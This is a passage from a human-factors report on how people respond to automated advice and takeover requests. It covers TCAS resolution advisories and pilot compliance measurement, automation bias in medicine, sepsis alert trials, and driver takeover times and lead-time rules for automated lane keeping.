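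TCAS can make up for some of this by strengthening the RA to 2,500 feet per minute. The stronger RA is designed for a response within 2.5 seconds and a pull of about a third of a g. If a pilot does nothing for 10 seconds and then responds to the stronger RA exactly as designed, the aircraft still gains about 440 feet. But this recovery depends on a pilot who has already missed a 5-second limit responding within 2.5 seconds.

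### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Response times usually cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, describes this shape well. For example, if the median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, the mean is 3.4 seconds, which looks comfortably below a 5-second limit.

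The share of late responses depends on how far the limit is above the median. The natural logarithm of the limit divided by the median, 5/3, is 0.51, or 1.02 times the spread. About 15% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so roughly one response in seven is late. 95% of people respond within 3 × e^(1.645 × 0.5), or about 6.8 seconds (the 95th percentile).

The remote-pilot study uses a distribution of this kind, with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. Those two figures imply that about 25% of responses take longer than 5 seconds and that the 95th percentile is 8.7 seconds.

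A designer should therefore decide what share of responses can acceptably be late and compare the response time at the corresponding percentile with the time budget. With the illustrative distribution, about 1% of pilots would miss a budget of 9.4 seconds, but about 12% would miss one of 5.4 seconds. In the earlier break-even example where the advice is often wrong, the limit was about 17%, so a person would still be worth having if they were late 15% of the time, but not 25%.

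It is best to time the whole response as a single interval. Adding up the mean times of its parts hides the slow responses, and adding up the parts' 95th percentiles usually overstates the 95th percentile of the whole, because someone who is slow to notice is not always slow to decide.

### Models of how pilots respond

Developers test collision-avoidance systems in simulation because they can't stage thousands of near-collisions, and the simulation needs a model of the pilot. In the standard model, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), every pilot responds to the first resolution advisory (RA) after exactly 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g. Pilots respond to later changes after 2.5 seconds, with 0.35 g if the RA reverses direction or requires a faster climb or descent.

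To allow for pilots who don't respond, analysts run the encounters twice, once with both crews responding and once with one crew doing nothing, and mix the results:

risk = *R* × (risk if both respond) + (1 − *R*) × (risk if one does not),

where *R* is the probability of a response. With illustrative risks of 1% and 10% and an *R* of 0.8, the result is 2.8%, of which 2 percentage points come from the crews that did nothing. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds.

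There is reasonable evidence for the 5-second figure as an average. *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) reports a NASA simulator study in which airline crews could respond within the time the TCAS logic allows. Twelve crews flew with TCAS, and those who saw more information about surrounding traffic were no faster on average. But the crews had trained on the system the day before, which probably made them quicker than crews who get an RA once in several years.

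Flight recorders give a better idea of how much pilots' delays vary. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* reports a mean delay of close to 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, in 79 RAs that four European airlines recorded between 2002 and 2004. If the delays were spread evenly around the mean, about half the pilots started later than the standard model assumes, and most also pulled less hard than it assumes.

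This variation matters most where the budget is tight. Above 42,000 feet, the standard pilot starts at 5 seconds, within the 5.4-second budget, so every response reaches the target in a simulation of the level encounter in the table. If delays instead follow a bell curve with the recorded mean and spread, about 38% of responses fall short. Early responses don't make up for late ones, because extra separation in one encounter doesn't protect the aircraft in another.

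Another weakness of the standard approach is that it uses the same *R* for every encounter. Londner and Moss built a model in which *R* varies, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*. They used 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, in which the first RA was a climb or a descent. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

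Londner and Moss then used software to find which features of an encounter went together with a response. The result was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that directly affect its probability. Five features pointed to pilot response:

- whether the RA reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent;
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways;
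- whether the RA was a climb or a descent;
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft;
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

A lookup table gives the probability of a response for each combination of the five factors. Londner and Moss applied it to nearly four million simulated encounters and compared the results with a model that used the average probability, 66%, for every encounter. Collision risk was 21% higher with the table than with the average when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

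The average response rate was the same in both models, so the difference comes from which encounters pilots don't respond to. In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters, 50 are low-risk and would lead to 5 near-collisions without a response, and 50 are high-risk and would lead to 25. If a response always prevents the near-collision and pilots respond 66% of the time in both groups, 10.2 near-collisions remain. If they instead respond to 82% of the low-risk encounters and 50% of the high-risk ones, the average is still 66%, but 13.4 near-collisions remain.

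The 21% may be too high. Many of the simulated high-risk encounters were head-on, but the recorded encounters with the same five features included some where the pilot could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the RA. Pilots in a real head-on encounter might therefore respond more often than the table predicts. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch.

Their model also predicts only whether a pilot responds. The radars took a reading about every 4.6 seconds, too infrequently to measure a 5-second delay, so every simulated pilot who responds still does so in the standard way. The 400-feet-per-minute criterion is suitable for detecting whether a pilot responded, but an aircraft climbing at that rate gains only about 130 feet in the 25-second case, even if the pilot starts on time.

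The Dutch study also varies the timing, running each encounter many times with randomly drawn pilot responses and sensor errors (Monte Carlo simulation). It found that conventional estimates of near-collision probability were often too low. Pilot performance contributed more to the remaining risk than the type of encounter or sensor errors, and pilots' failure to respond affected that risk far more than the choice between TCAS and its successor, ACAS Xa.

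The fixed-delay model is good enough for design decisions that require comparing two versions of the software under identical conditions. Estimating the actual risk requires the probability that the person responds and the spread of delays, and both should depend on the situation if the data allow it.

### Earlier advice brings more false alarms

Warning sooner would give pilots more time to act, but the warnings would be less reliable. TCAS predicts by extending each aircraft's current path in a straight line, and the further ahead it predicts, the more often an aircraft will have left that line.

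Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and its crew intends to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft that is horizontally close. TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it calculates when the two will be at the same height if the climb continues. With a 15-second threshold, it would issue a resolution advisory (RA) at a height difference of 750 feet, but the crew levels off before then. With a 25-second threshold, the RA comes at 1,250 feet, just before the crew would have levelled off anyway, and with a 35-second threshold it comes at 1,750 feet.

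EUROCONTROL reports that most resolution advisories (RAs) occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, and that in Europe more than two-thirds occur while the aircraft still have the separation that air traffic control requires. Crews can avoid many of these alerts by slowing the climb. At 1,500 feet per minute, the predicted crossing would not trigger an RA for the same aircraft, even with a 35-second threshold.

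Katz and colleagues warn that needless alerts distract pilots and can make them trust the system less. A small loss of trust can cancel the benefit of the extra time from an earlier warning. In the illustration above, with *R* at 0.8, the risk was 2.8%. If an earlier warning halves the risk when both crews respond, from 1% to 0.5%, but the additional false alarms lower *R* to 0.75, the total risk rises slightly to 2.9%.

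TCAS handles the trade-off with fixed thresholds for each altitude band. ACAS Xa, which European rules also accept, gives each possible action a penalty that reflects both the danger of a collision and the disruption of an alert. Every second, it selects the action with the lowest penalty. It generally alerts earlier than TCAS in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones, but their alert times differ by less than 3 seconds on average.

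In one validation study, ACAS Xa produced about 60% fewer RAs than TCAS and was 16% to 24% safer when pilots followed them. These figures are based on the standard pilot model, and the Dutch simulations found that conventional methods underestimate near-collisions by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS, so its safety advantage may be smaller. Like TCAS, ACAS Xa is designed for a 5-second pilot response, which limits how long it can wait before issuing an RA.

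## Measuring how promptly and correctly people carry out automated advice

To use the break-even test, a designer needs a value for *f*, the share of good advice that people reject or carry out badly. The designer can get one from records of real operations, but it depends heavily on what counts as carrying out the advice. In Europe, analysts using essentially the same radar recordings first put the share of correct responses to resolution advisories (RAs) at 38%, then at 55% a few months later.

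### A year of RAs on European radar

When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, collected these reports for EUROCONTROL over 12 months in the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,373 RAs, or one for every 6,567 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get an RA about every eight years.

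Two-thirds were Level Off RAs, which require the crew to reduce vertical speed to zero. They typically come when an aircraft is about to level off anyway.

Drozdowski and Michalski counted a resolution advisory (RA) as followed if the aircraft's vertical speed was in the required range eight seconds after the RA began. They took a second reading at 12 seconds for RAs that lasted long enough. They left out RAs shorter than eight seconds, because the crew had little chance to respond, and could not assess RAs that only forbid certain vertical speeds, because the radar message omits the limit. The percentages therefore cover about a thousand of the 1,373 first RAs.

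| Response | At 8 seconds | At 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The improvement at 12 seconds comes almost entirely from Level Off RAs. In the corrected counts in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the share of RAs followed rises between 8 and 12 seconds from 43% to 63% for Level Off RAs and from 25% to 31% for descents, but falls from 22% to 21% for climbs. The two readings also cover different sets of encounters, since 57 of the 148 climb RAs in progress at 8 seconds had ended by 12 seconds and dropped out.

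Radar measures pilots' responses to RAs imprecisely. The tracking software updates every four seconds and the RA messages carry no time stamp, so a reading "at 8 seconds" may really come 11 seconds after the RA, which makes pilots seem faster than they were. The software also smooths the vertical speed, so a real change can show up late and make pilots seem slower. Flight recorders avoid both problems, but airlines seldom share their findings.

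### Why the result changed

Most of the 34% figure for opposite responses is an artefact of the original criterion, now called Method A. Analysts compared the vertical speed at 8 seconds with a fixed range and ignored what the aircraft had been doing before. After a Level Off RA in a climb, any climb faster than 500 feet per minute counted as opposite.

A typical aircraft in these cases is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. The standard pilot waits 5 seconds, then slows the climb at 0.25 g, or by about 483 feet per minute every second. At 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so a pilot who responded exactly as the designers assumed would have been recorded as flying the wrong way.

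After experts raised objections of this kind, EUROCONTROL published a new edition in February 2021. It removed some duplicate encounters and added Method B, which takes the starting speed, the reaction time and the limits on acceleration into account. For an RA that requires an upward change, the pilot is following it if the vertical speed *t* seconds after the RA exceeds

target = min(*V*₀ + 483 × (*t* − 5), *R*) − 300,

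where *V*₀ is the vertical speed when the RA came, *R* is the speed the RA requires, and all speeds are in feet per minute. The 300 allows for errors in the radar data. For a downward change the signs reverse.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when it receives a climb resolution advisory (RA). The target vertical speed 8 seconds later is about −350 feet per minute, so a pilot who is still descending at 300 feet per minute passes. Method A classes the same response as "opposite". By 12 seconds the allowance has run out, and under either method the aircraft must be climbing at more than 1,200 feet per minute.

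The corrected data give these results at 8 seconds:

| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | included in "weak" | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

In their first article, Drozdowski and Michalski reported that crews increased their vertical speed after about 40% of Level Off RAs. Method B, which measures the change in vertical speed, gives one such case in 759.

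Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a higher share of correct reactions, 58.7%, citing EUROCONTROL's April 2021 edition. That figure matches the Method B results for airline and cargo flights alone (468 of 798 RAs). The share was 40% for business jets and 41% for military and other aircraft, which brings the total down to 55%.

The February 2022 edition did not change the compliance figures. They were still current in March 2025, when SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, last updated its *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

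Method B has since become more widely accepted. The online calculator that SKYbrary describes in *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* uses only this method, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) planned to add it in 2025 to the data service through which airlines compare their flights. Nobody has yet published a check of either method against a large set of flight recordings, but Method B is fairer to pilots because it does not require a manoeuvre the aircraft could not have completed.

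### What the fairer method still finds

Most of the gain from Method B is in Level Off RAs, where the share followed rises from 43% to 63%. The share for climb and descend RAs together rises only from 24% to 31%.

Pilots did worst from level flight, the case used in the previous section's calculations. Of 38 crews that were flying level when they received a climb or descend RA, two followed it, 11 responded weakly, 24 made no measurable change and one went the wrong way. The sample is small and some of the crews may have had good reasons, but the results are hard to reconcile with a simulation in which every pilot starts to climb after 5 seconds.

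Pilots did not reliably follow second RAs either, although these can compensate for a slow response to the first. In 29 cases, the second RA was a climb, a descent, a reversal or an increase in rate. By Method A, 18 of the 29 responses were too weak or in the opposite direction.

It is harder to say whether poor responses brought aircraft closer together. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters with a single RA in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. After descend RAs, the average vertical distance was 393 feet when the pilot followed the RA, 336 feet after a weak response and 250 feet after none. This is the expected order, but the groups contain only five, three and nine encounters, so the sizes of the differences mean little. In one encounter where the pilot did not respond to a climb RA, the vertical distance shrank to 24 feet.

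A compliance rate also leaves out flights on which the system could not give advice. Over 14 days, about 1.4% of recorded airline flights had TCAS out of service, and a further 0.6% flew with RAs switched off, apparently in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode.

### Five ways of getting it wrong

Execution can fail in five ways, and each leaves a different trace. The thresholds are those of Method B for a climb RA.

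| Failure | What the pilot does | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carries on as before | Vertical speed stays within 300 ft/min of its starting value |
| Late | Flies the right manoeuvre, but starts after the limit | Falls short at first, then catches up |
| Weak | Pulls too gently or settles at too low a rate | Right direction, but short of the target throughout |
| Opposite | Descends, or descends faster | Changes by more than 300 ft/min the wrong way |
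| Excessive | Climbs faster than required | Exceeds 2,200 ft/min |

Neither method has a class for late responses, and a single reading cannot identify them. For example, two pilots in level flight might receive a climb RA. One does nothing for 7 seconds, then pulls with the full 0.25 g. The other starts at 5 seconds but pulls a third as hard. At 8 seconds both are climbing at 483 feet per minute, and Method B classes both as "weak". At 12 seconds, the late pilot has reached the required 1,500 feet per minute and the other is at about 1,130.

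Late responses and gentle ones need different remedies. A pilot who responds late needs a more noticeable alert or more practice, whereas one who responds too gently may be worried about the passengers or may not know how hard to pull. Comparing the radar readings at 8 and 12 seconds gives some idea of which was more common. Of 66 crews who responded weakly to an upward Level Off RA at 8 seconds, 35 were following it by 12 seconds, so many of them were just late. After climb RAs, 37 weak responses could be checked again at 12 seconds, and 33 were still weak. Of the crews who had done nothing by 8 seconds, none was following the climb RA at 12 seconds in the 22 cases where it was still in force.

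Compliance measurements can miss brief errors. In *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), IATA and EUROCONTROL describe pilots who first moved the wrong way and corrected themselves within seconds. A reading at 8 seconds may show nothing unusual, so the guidance recommends looking for these cases separately in flight-recorder data.

Excessive responses can be dangerous, because an aircraft that climbs too far can come into conflict with a third aircraft, and a violent pull can injure people in the cabin. Under Method A, the share of excessive responses rose from 4% at 8 seconds to 20% at 16 seconds, mainly because crews overshot after Level Off RAs.

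### Writing a compliance criterion

The dispute over the two methods came down to details that the first criterion had left out. Anyone who writes a criterion for another system has to settle the same points:

1. **When the clock starts.** It should start when the advice reaches the person, not when a distant computer logs it.
2. **The starting state.** The same final speed can be a large correction for one aircraft and no change for another.
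3. **What the machine can physically do.** The target should rise with time no faster than the vehicle can respond.
4. **The tolerance.** It should reflect the error of the instrument, which is smaller for a flight recorder than for radar.
5. **Late and weak responses.** These need separate labels and at least two readings.
6. **Which cases count.** This covers advice that ended early, advice that the data cannot assess, and cases where the person had a valid reason to do something else.

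With good flight-recorder data, a prompt and correct response to a first climb RA might be defined by two requirements. The pilot must start the climb within 5 seconds of the RA. From then until the RA changes or ends, the vertical speed must be no more than 300 feet per minute below what a 0.25 g pull would have produced, up to the required 1,500 feet per minute, and must never exceed 2,200. Cases in which a stall, wind-shear or terrain warning was also active go in a separate list, because those warnings take precedence over an RA.

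This kind of criterion measures the pilot's performance. To assess safety, an analyst would also need to know how much height the aircraft gained, since even a weak climb adds some separation. Counting weak responses as successes would raise the European figure to 85%. Londner and Moss got 66% from American radar data, counting a response as a success if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds.

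These choices affect design decisions. If every RA was good advice, *f* could be 0.62 under Method A or 0.15 if weak responses count as successes. For a pilot who catches half of all wrong advice, the break-even error rate is then 55% or 23%, respectively. Both are far above any plausible error rate for TCAS, so the conclusion for TCAS is the same either way. For a less reliable system, the conclusion might depend on the criterion alone.

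### Why pilots depart from an RA

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, whereas a simulator lets researchers recreate the pressures on the crew. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) drew on a series of experiments in which airline pilots flew with a working TCAS while a controller directed them into a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement, which left them free to weigh the RA against the traffic and the controller's instructions. Ordering them to obey every RA would have removed much of the behaviour the experiments were meant to study.

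The other main source is pilots' own reports. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* summarises 3,800 responses from 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017. About 36% of the pilots had experienced an RA, and the analysts estimated that crews had not followed around 11% of RAs. That is far below the 45% in the radar data, but close to the 10% that Method B classes as no response or an opposite response. This may be because pilots remember deciding not to follow an RA but do not notice when they follow one weakly. The survey was also voluntary, and some pilots may have preferred not to report a lapse.

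Seeing other traffic was the most common reason for not following an RA, at 45% of the RAs not followed. Ignoring an RA is understandable when a pilot can see an aircraft passing safely, but the pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft, and ignoring the RA undoes the coordination between the two TCAS units. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 received a climb RA but kept descending. Its crew reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew, who had responded correctly, then received a second RA that reversed their descent into a climb.

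Seeing the other aircraft cannot explain every failure to follow an RA. Above about 29,000 feet, where closing speeds are higher and pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, they followed only 4 of 28 climb RAs, as measured by Method A.

Even experienced crews can respond wrongly to conflicting instructions. Over Switzerland in June 2011, a controller cleared a Hahn Air business jet to descend while its collision avoidance system, TCAS, was instructing the crew to climb. The crew, both management pilots, descended and passed 0.6 nautical miles from an airliner, with 50 feet of vertical separation. The investigators could find no explanation for the crew's descent. The same kind of conflict preceded the Überlingen collision of 2002.

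Controllers' instructions before an RA can also make a good response to it less likely. FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers reacted to the first EUROCONTROL figures by asking controllers not to make crews hold a high vertical speed all the way to their cleared level unless necessary, because this causes needless Level Off RAs. Some pilots are thought to delay responding to such an RA until they reach the level where they meant to stop anyway, which would fit the late responses in the radar data.

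The evidence on surprise is less direct. According to the survey summary, pilots whose instructors do not warn them that an RA is coming tend to react better to real ones. IATA and EUROCONTROL accordingly recommend that instructors introduce RAs unannounced. The usual simulator exercise, in which everyone knows an RA is coming, mostly tests whether the pilot can fly the manoeuvre.

Training is limited for the rarer types of resolution advisory (RA). It covers an RA that takes the aircraft through the other's altitude only about 30% of the time, and about 5% of the pilots involved in an RA that was not followed had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Near Sudbury, Ontario, in October 2016, two turboprops came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. One captain had received an instruction to maintain vertical speed but manoeuvred against it. The simulator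 syllabus at one of the airlines had covered only climbs, descents and their reversals. The company's procedures also permitted the captain's manoeuvre, so it would have counted as correct under a criterion based on those procedures.

Crews sometimes have good reason not to follow an RA. In 15% of the reported cases the RA ended before the crew could act, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. Altogether, the analysts thought crews might have had a valid reason in about 38% of the cases where they did not follow the RA, so a compliance rate of 100% is the wrong goal.

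### When following the advice is the mistake

Pilots who ignore a resolution advisory rely on the machine too little. Automation bias is the opposite failing, a tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a controller relies on a debris detector and overlooks an object the detector missed. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having the information to reject it.

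An ordinary compliance rate doesn't show errors of commission, because a person who carries out wrong advice promptly and accurately counts as fully compliant. To find these errors, researchers deliberately include wrong advice and record who catches it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The researchers said the suggestions came from an AI system and made some of them wrong on purpose.

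| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column estimates *c*, the share of errors caught, and the middle column gives *f*, the share of good advice spoiled, as roughly 0.2. By the break-even formula, an inexperienced radiologist improves on the machine only if it is wrong more than about half the time, and a very experienced one only if it is wrong more than about 28% of the time. The formula treats all misclassifications as equally harmful, which they are not, and a reader in an experiment may take less care than one with a real patient. Still, experience more than doubled the share of errors caught and barely changed the share of good advice spoiled.

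People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the flawed advice scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others.

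### Sepsis alerts

Responses to clinical alerts are harder to score than responses to resolution advisories (RAs). A nurse or doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may be right, because many of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. The best-known attempt to relate responses to outcomes is a study of TREWS, an alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on the use of TREWS to monitor 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients who had sepsis and whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed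 within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

The result is consistent with delay causing deaths, but also with prompt confirmation being a sign of an easier case or a better-staffed ward, because nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians confirm an alert quickly when the signs of sepsis are plain, and patients with unclear signs may have other serious illnesses that make them more likely to die. A ward that is too busy to answer an alert may also be too busy to do other things well. The adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Confirming an alert also doesn't treat the patient, although a companion paper by the same group found that the first order for antibiotics came a median of 1.85 hours sooner after prompt confirmation.

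That companion paper, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, also shows why agreement is a poor measure here. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. EUROCONTROL's first compliance rate was also 38%, but the TREWS figure means something quite different, because an unconfirmed alert may be a false alarm that the clinician caught.

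Randomised trials vary the alert itself, so they don't have to compare fast clinicians with slow ones. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial on 45 wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software calculated alerts on every ward from the start, but staff could see them only after the researchers switched them on, a few wards at a time in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. Staff who could see an alert were more likely to measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours. But some harms became more common, including a bowel infection associated with antibiotics.

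Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested a broader warning of deterioration in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. Their software uses how often and in what way nurses record observations, on the reasoning that a worried nurse checks a patient more. They randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, covering more than 60,000 hospital stays. In units with the warning, the risk of death at any given moment was about 36% lower, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent. The extra transfers probably mean that staff acted on the warning, though in a before-and-after audit they might have looked like a failure.

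Both trials measure the combined effect of the alert and the human response, including any delays and dismissals, which is the right measure for deciding whether to install the software. They do not isolate the loss from delay, *k*, because neither trial varied how quickly clinicians responded. A hospital could estimate *k* better by randomising who receives the alert, for instance the nurse alone or the nurse and the doctor at once, and comparing time to treatment and deaths.

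## Giving control back to a person when automation stops

A takeover request, unlike advice, comes without a solution, so the driver first has to rebuild a picture of the road. Human-factors researchers call this picture situation awareness. It involves seeing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who drive by hand keep it up to date without trying, because steering and braking depend on it. When automation steers and brakes, drivers look at the road less, and their picture of the traffic soon goes out of date. Pilots face the same problem when an autopilot disconnects, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

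### From the request to competent driving

Suppose a driver is watching a video when the takeover request sounds. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request;
2. leave the video and look at the road;
3. put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals;
4. work out what is happening and choose a response;
5. steer or brake deliberately;
6. bring the car back to a steady speed and position.

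The steps overlap, and a driver may grip the wheel before understanding why. Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found two conventions. Some studies stop at step 3, for example when the hands touch the wheel. Others stop at step 5, usually when the wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, partly because the time to step 3 hardly varies between situations. Returning the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex, so a study that times only that movement will miss the effect of a difficult scene.

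For safety, the important measure is the time until the person is driving competently (step 6). This is longer than the response delay defined earlier, which is the time to step 5, and few studies measure it directly. Drivers' response delay averages about 2.7 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for pilots who receive an RA. But the pilot is flying a manoeuvre that TCAS chose, whereas a driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds may not yet know whether there is a lorry close behind. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that the review cites, drivers still had poor situation awareness with 7 seconds' notice.

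### What makes a takeover slow

Across 520 cases from the literature, the mean takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, which probably explains much of the difference.

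Liang and colleagues also list results from individual experiments, which give an idea of how much each influence matters:

| What changed | Mean takeover time before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic to dense traffic | 2.58 s | 3.52 s |
| No phone call to phone call, in dense traffic | 3.52 s | 3.66 s |
| Visual request to visual request with vibration, while watching a video | 2.42 s | 1.88 s |
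| Reaching the hazard in 5 s to reaching it in 7 s | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Younger drivers to older drivers, while reading | 3.61 s | 4.33 s |

Dense traffic added almost a second to takeover time. A phone call added very little, but it leaves the eyes free, and the review finds that mentally demanding tasks generally lengthen takeovers. Adding vibration or sound to a visual request saved up to about half a second. The effect of age is uncertain, since another experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. Individual drivers also varied by about a second or more around most of these means, so the driver can matter as much as the design of the warning.

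Drivers who have little time to take over respond faster, but they tend to overreact, for instance by braking or swerving too hard. A designer who judged a system by takeover time alone would therefore prefer a shorter warning, although it produces worse driving.

### How early the request should come

Takeover researchers usually define the time budget as the time the car would take to reach the hazard at its current speed. "Lead time" is a clearer name, because the driver has to act well before the car gets there.

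For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h with a lead time of 7 seconds is 233 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 93 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the driver must start braking within 4.2 seconds. In the experiment with dense traffic and a phone call, the mean takeover time was 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, about 28% of these drivers would start too late to stop. They could still change lanes, but a free lane is hardest to find in dense traffic.

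The studies in the review recommend lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time in each study from the lead time it recommended, and the remainder averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They call this remainder the takeover buffer, and it gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and settle.

The 6-second figure is weaker than it looks, because in eight of the ten studies behind it, the recommended lead time was at least as long as the longest one the researchers tested. Those studies show that more time was better within the range they tested, but cannot show where the benefit ends.

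Giving drivers more warning seems to help only up to a point. A driver who is asked to take over long before anything happens may take the request for a false alarm, and one study that tried lead times of up to 60 seconds recommended 10. But in another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed lead time suits everyone and propose that the car predict how long each takeover will take and add a buffer. To do this, the car would have to judge the driver's state as it drives. Cameras that track where the driver is looking can help, but poor light or an obstructed view of the face can stop them from working.

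### When the driver does not respond

A driver may not respond to a request to take over, however early it comes, and the rules for automated lane keeping provide for this. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorway-type roads. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes such a system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". The original regulation, in force since January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

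The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. When the car issues one, it must switch off any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving, according to UNECE. This does not affect the driver's own phone. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

If the driver does not take over, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car may begin this manoeuvre at once if it or the system has a severe failure.

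At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The whole sequence takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. A sudden obstacle will often be much closer than that, so the system must also be able to brake or steer in an emergency without waiting for the driver.

When a driver misses the 10-second deadline, the car stops, in most cases without a crash, so the deadline is not a time budget in the earlier sense. Under the distribution used above, fewer than one distracted driver in a thousand would take longer than 10 seconds to make a first input. That distribution does not cover drivers who are asleep or ill, and the stopping manoeuvre exists mainly for them. The manoeuvre's main weakness is that a car standing in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

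In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted rules for systems that can drive without anyone ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of worldwide requirements, under which the manufacturer must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. These requirements also call for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after the vehicles enter service. A vehicle with no driver on board has nobody to receive a takeover request, so its manufacturer must show that it can reach a safe state by itself.

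### When there is no request

All of this assumes that the system detects when it has reached its limit. With the more common driver-assistance systems, the driver has to notice failures that the system does not detect. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied these silent failures in a driving simulator.

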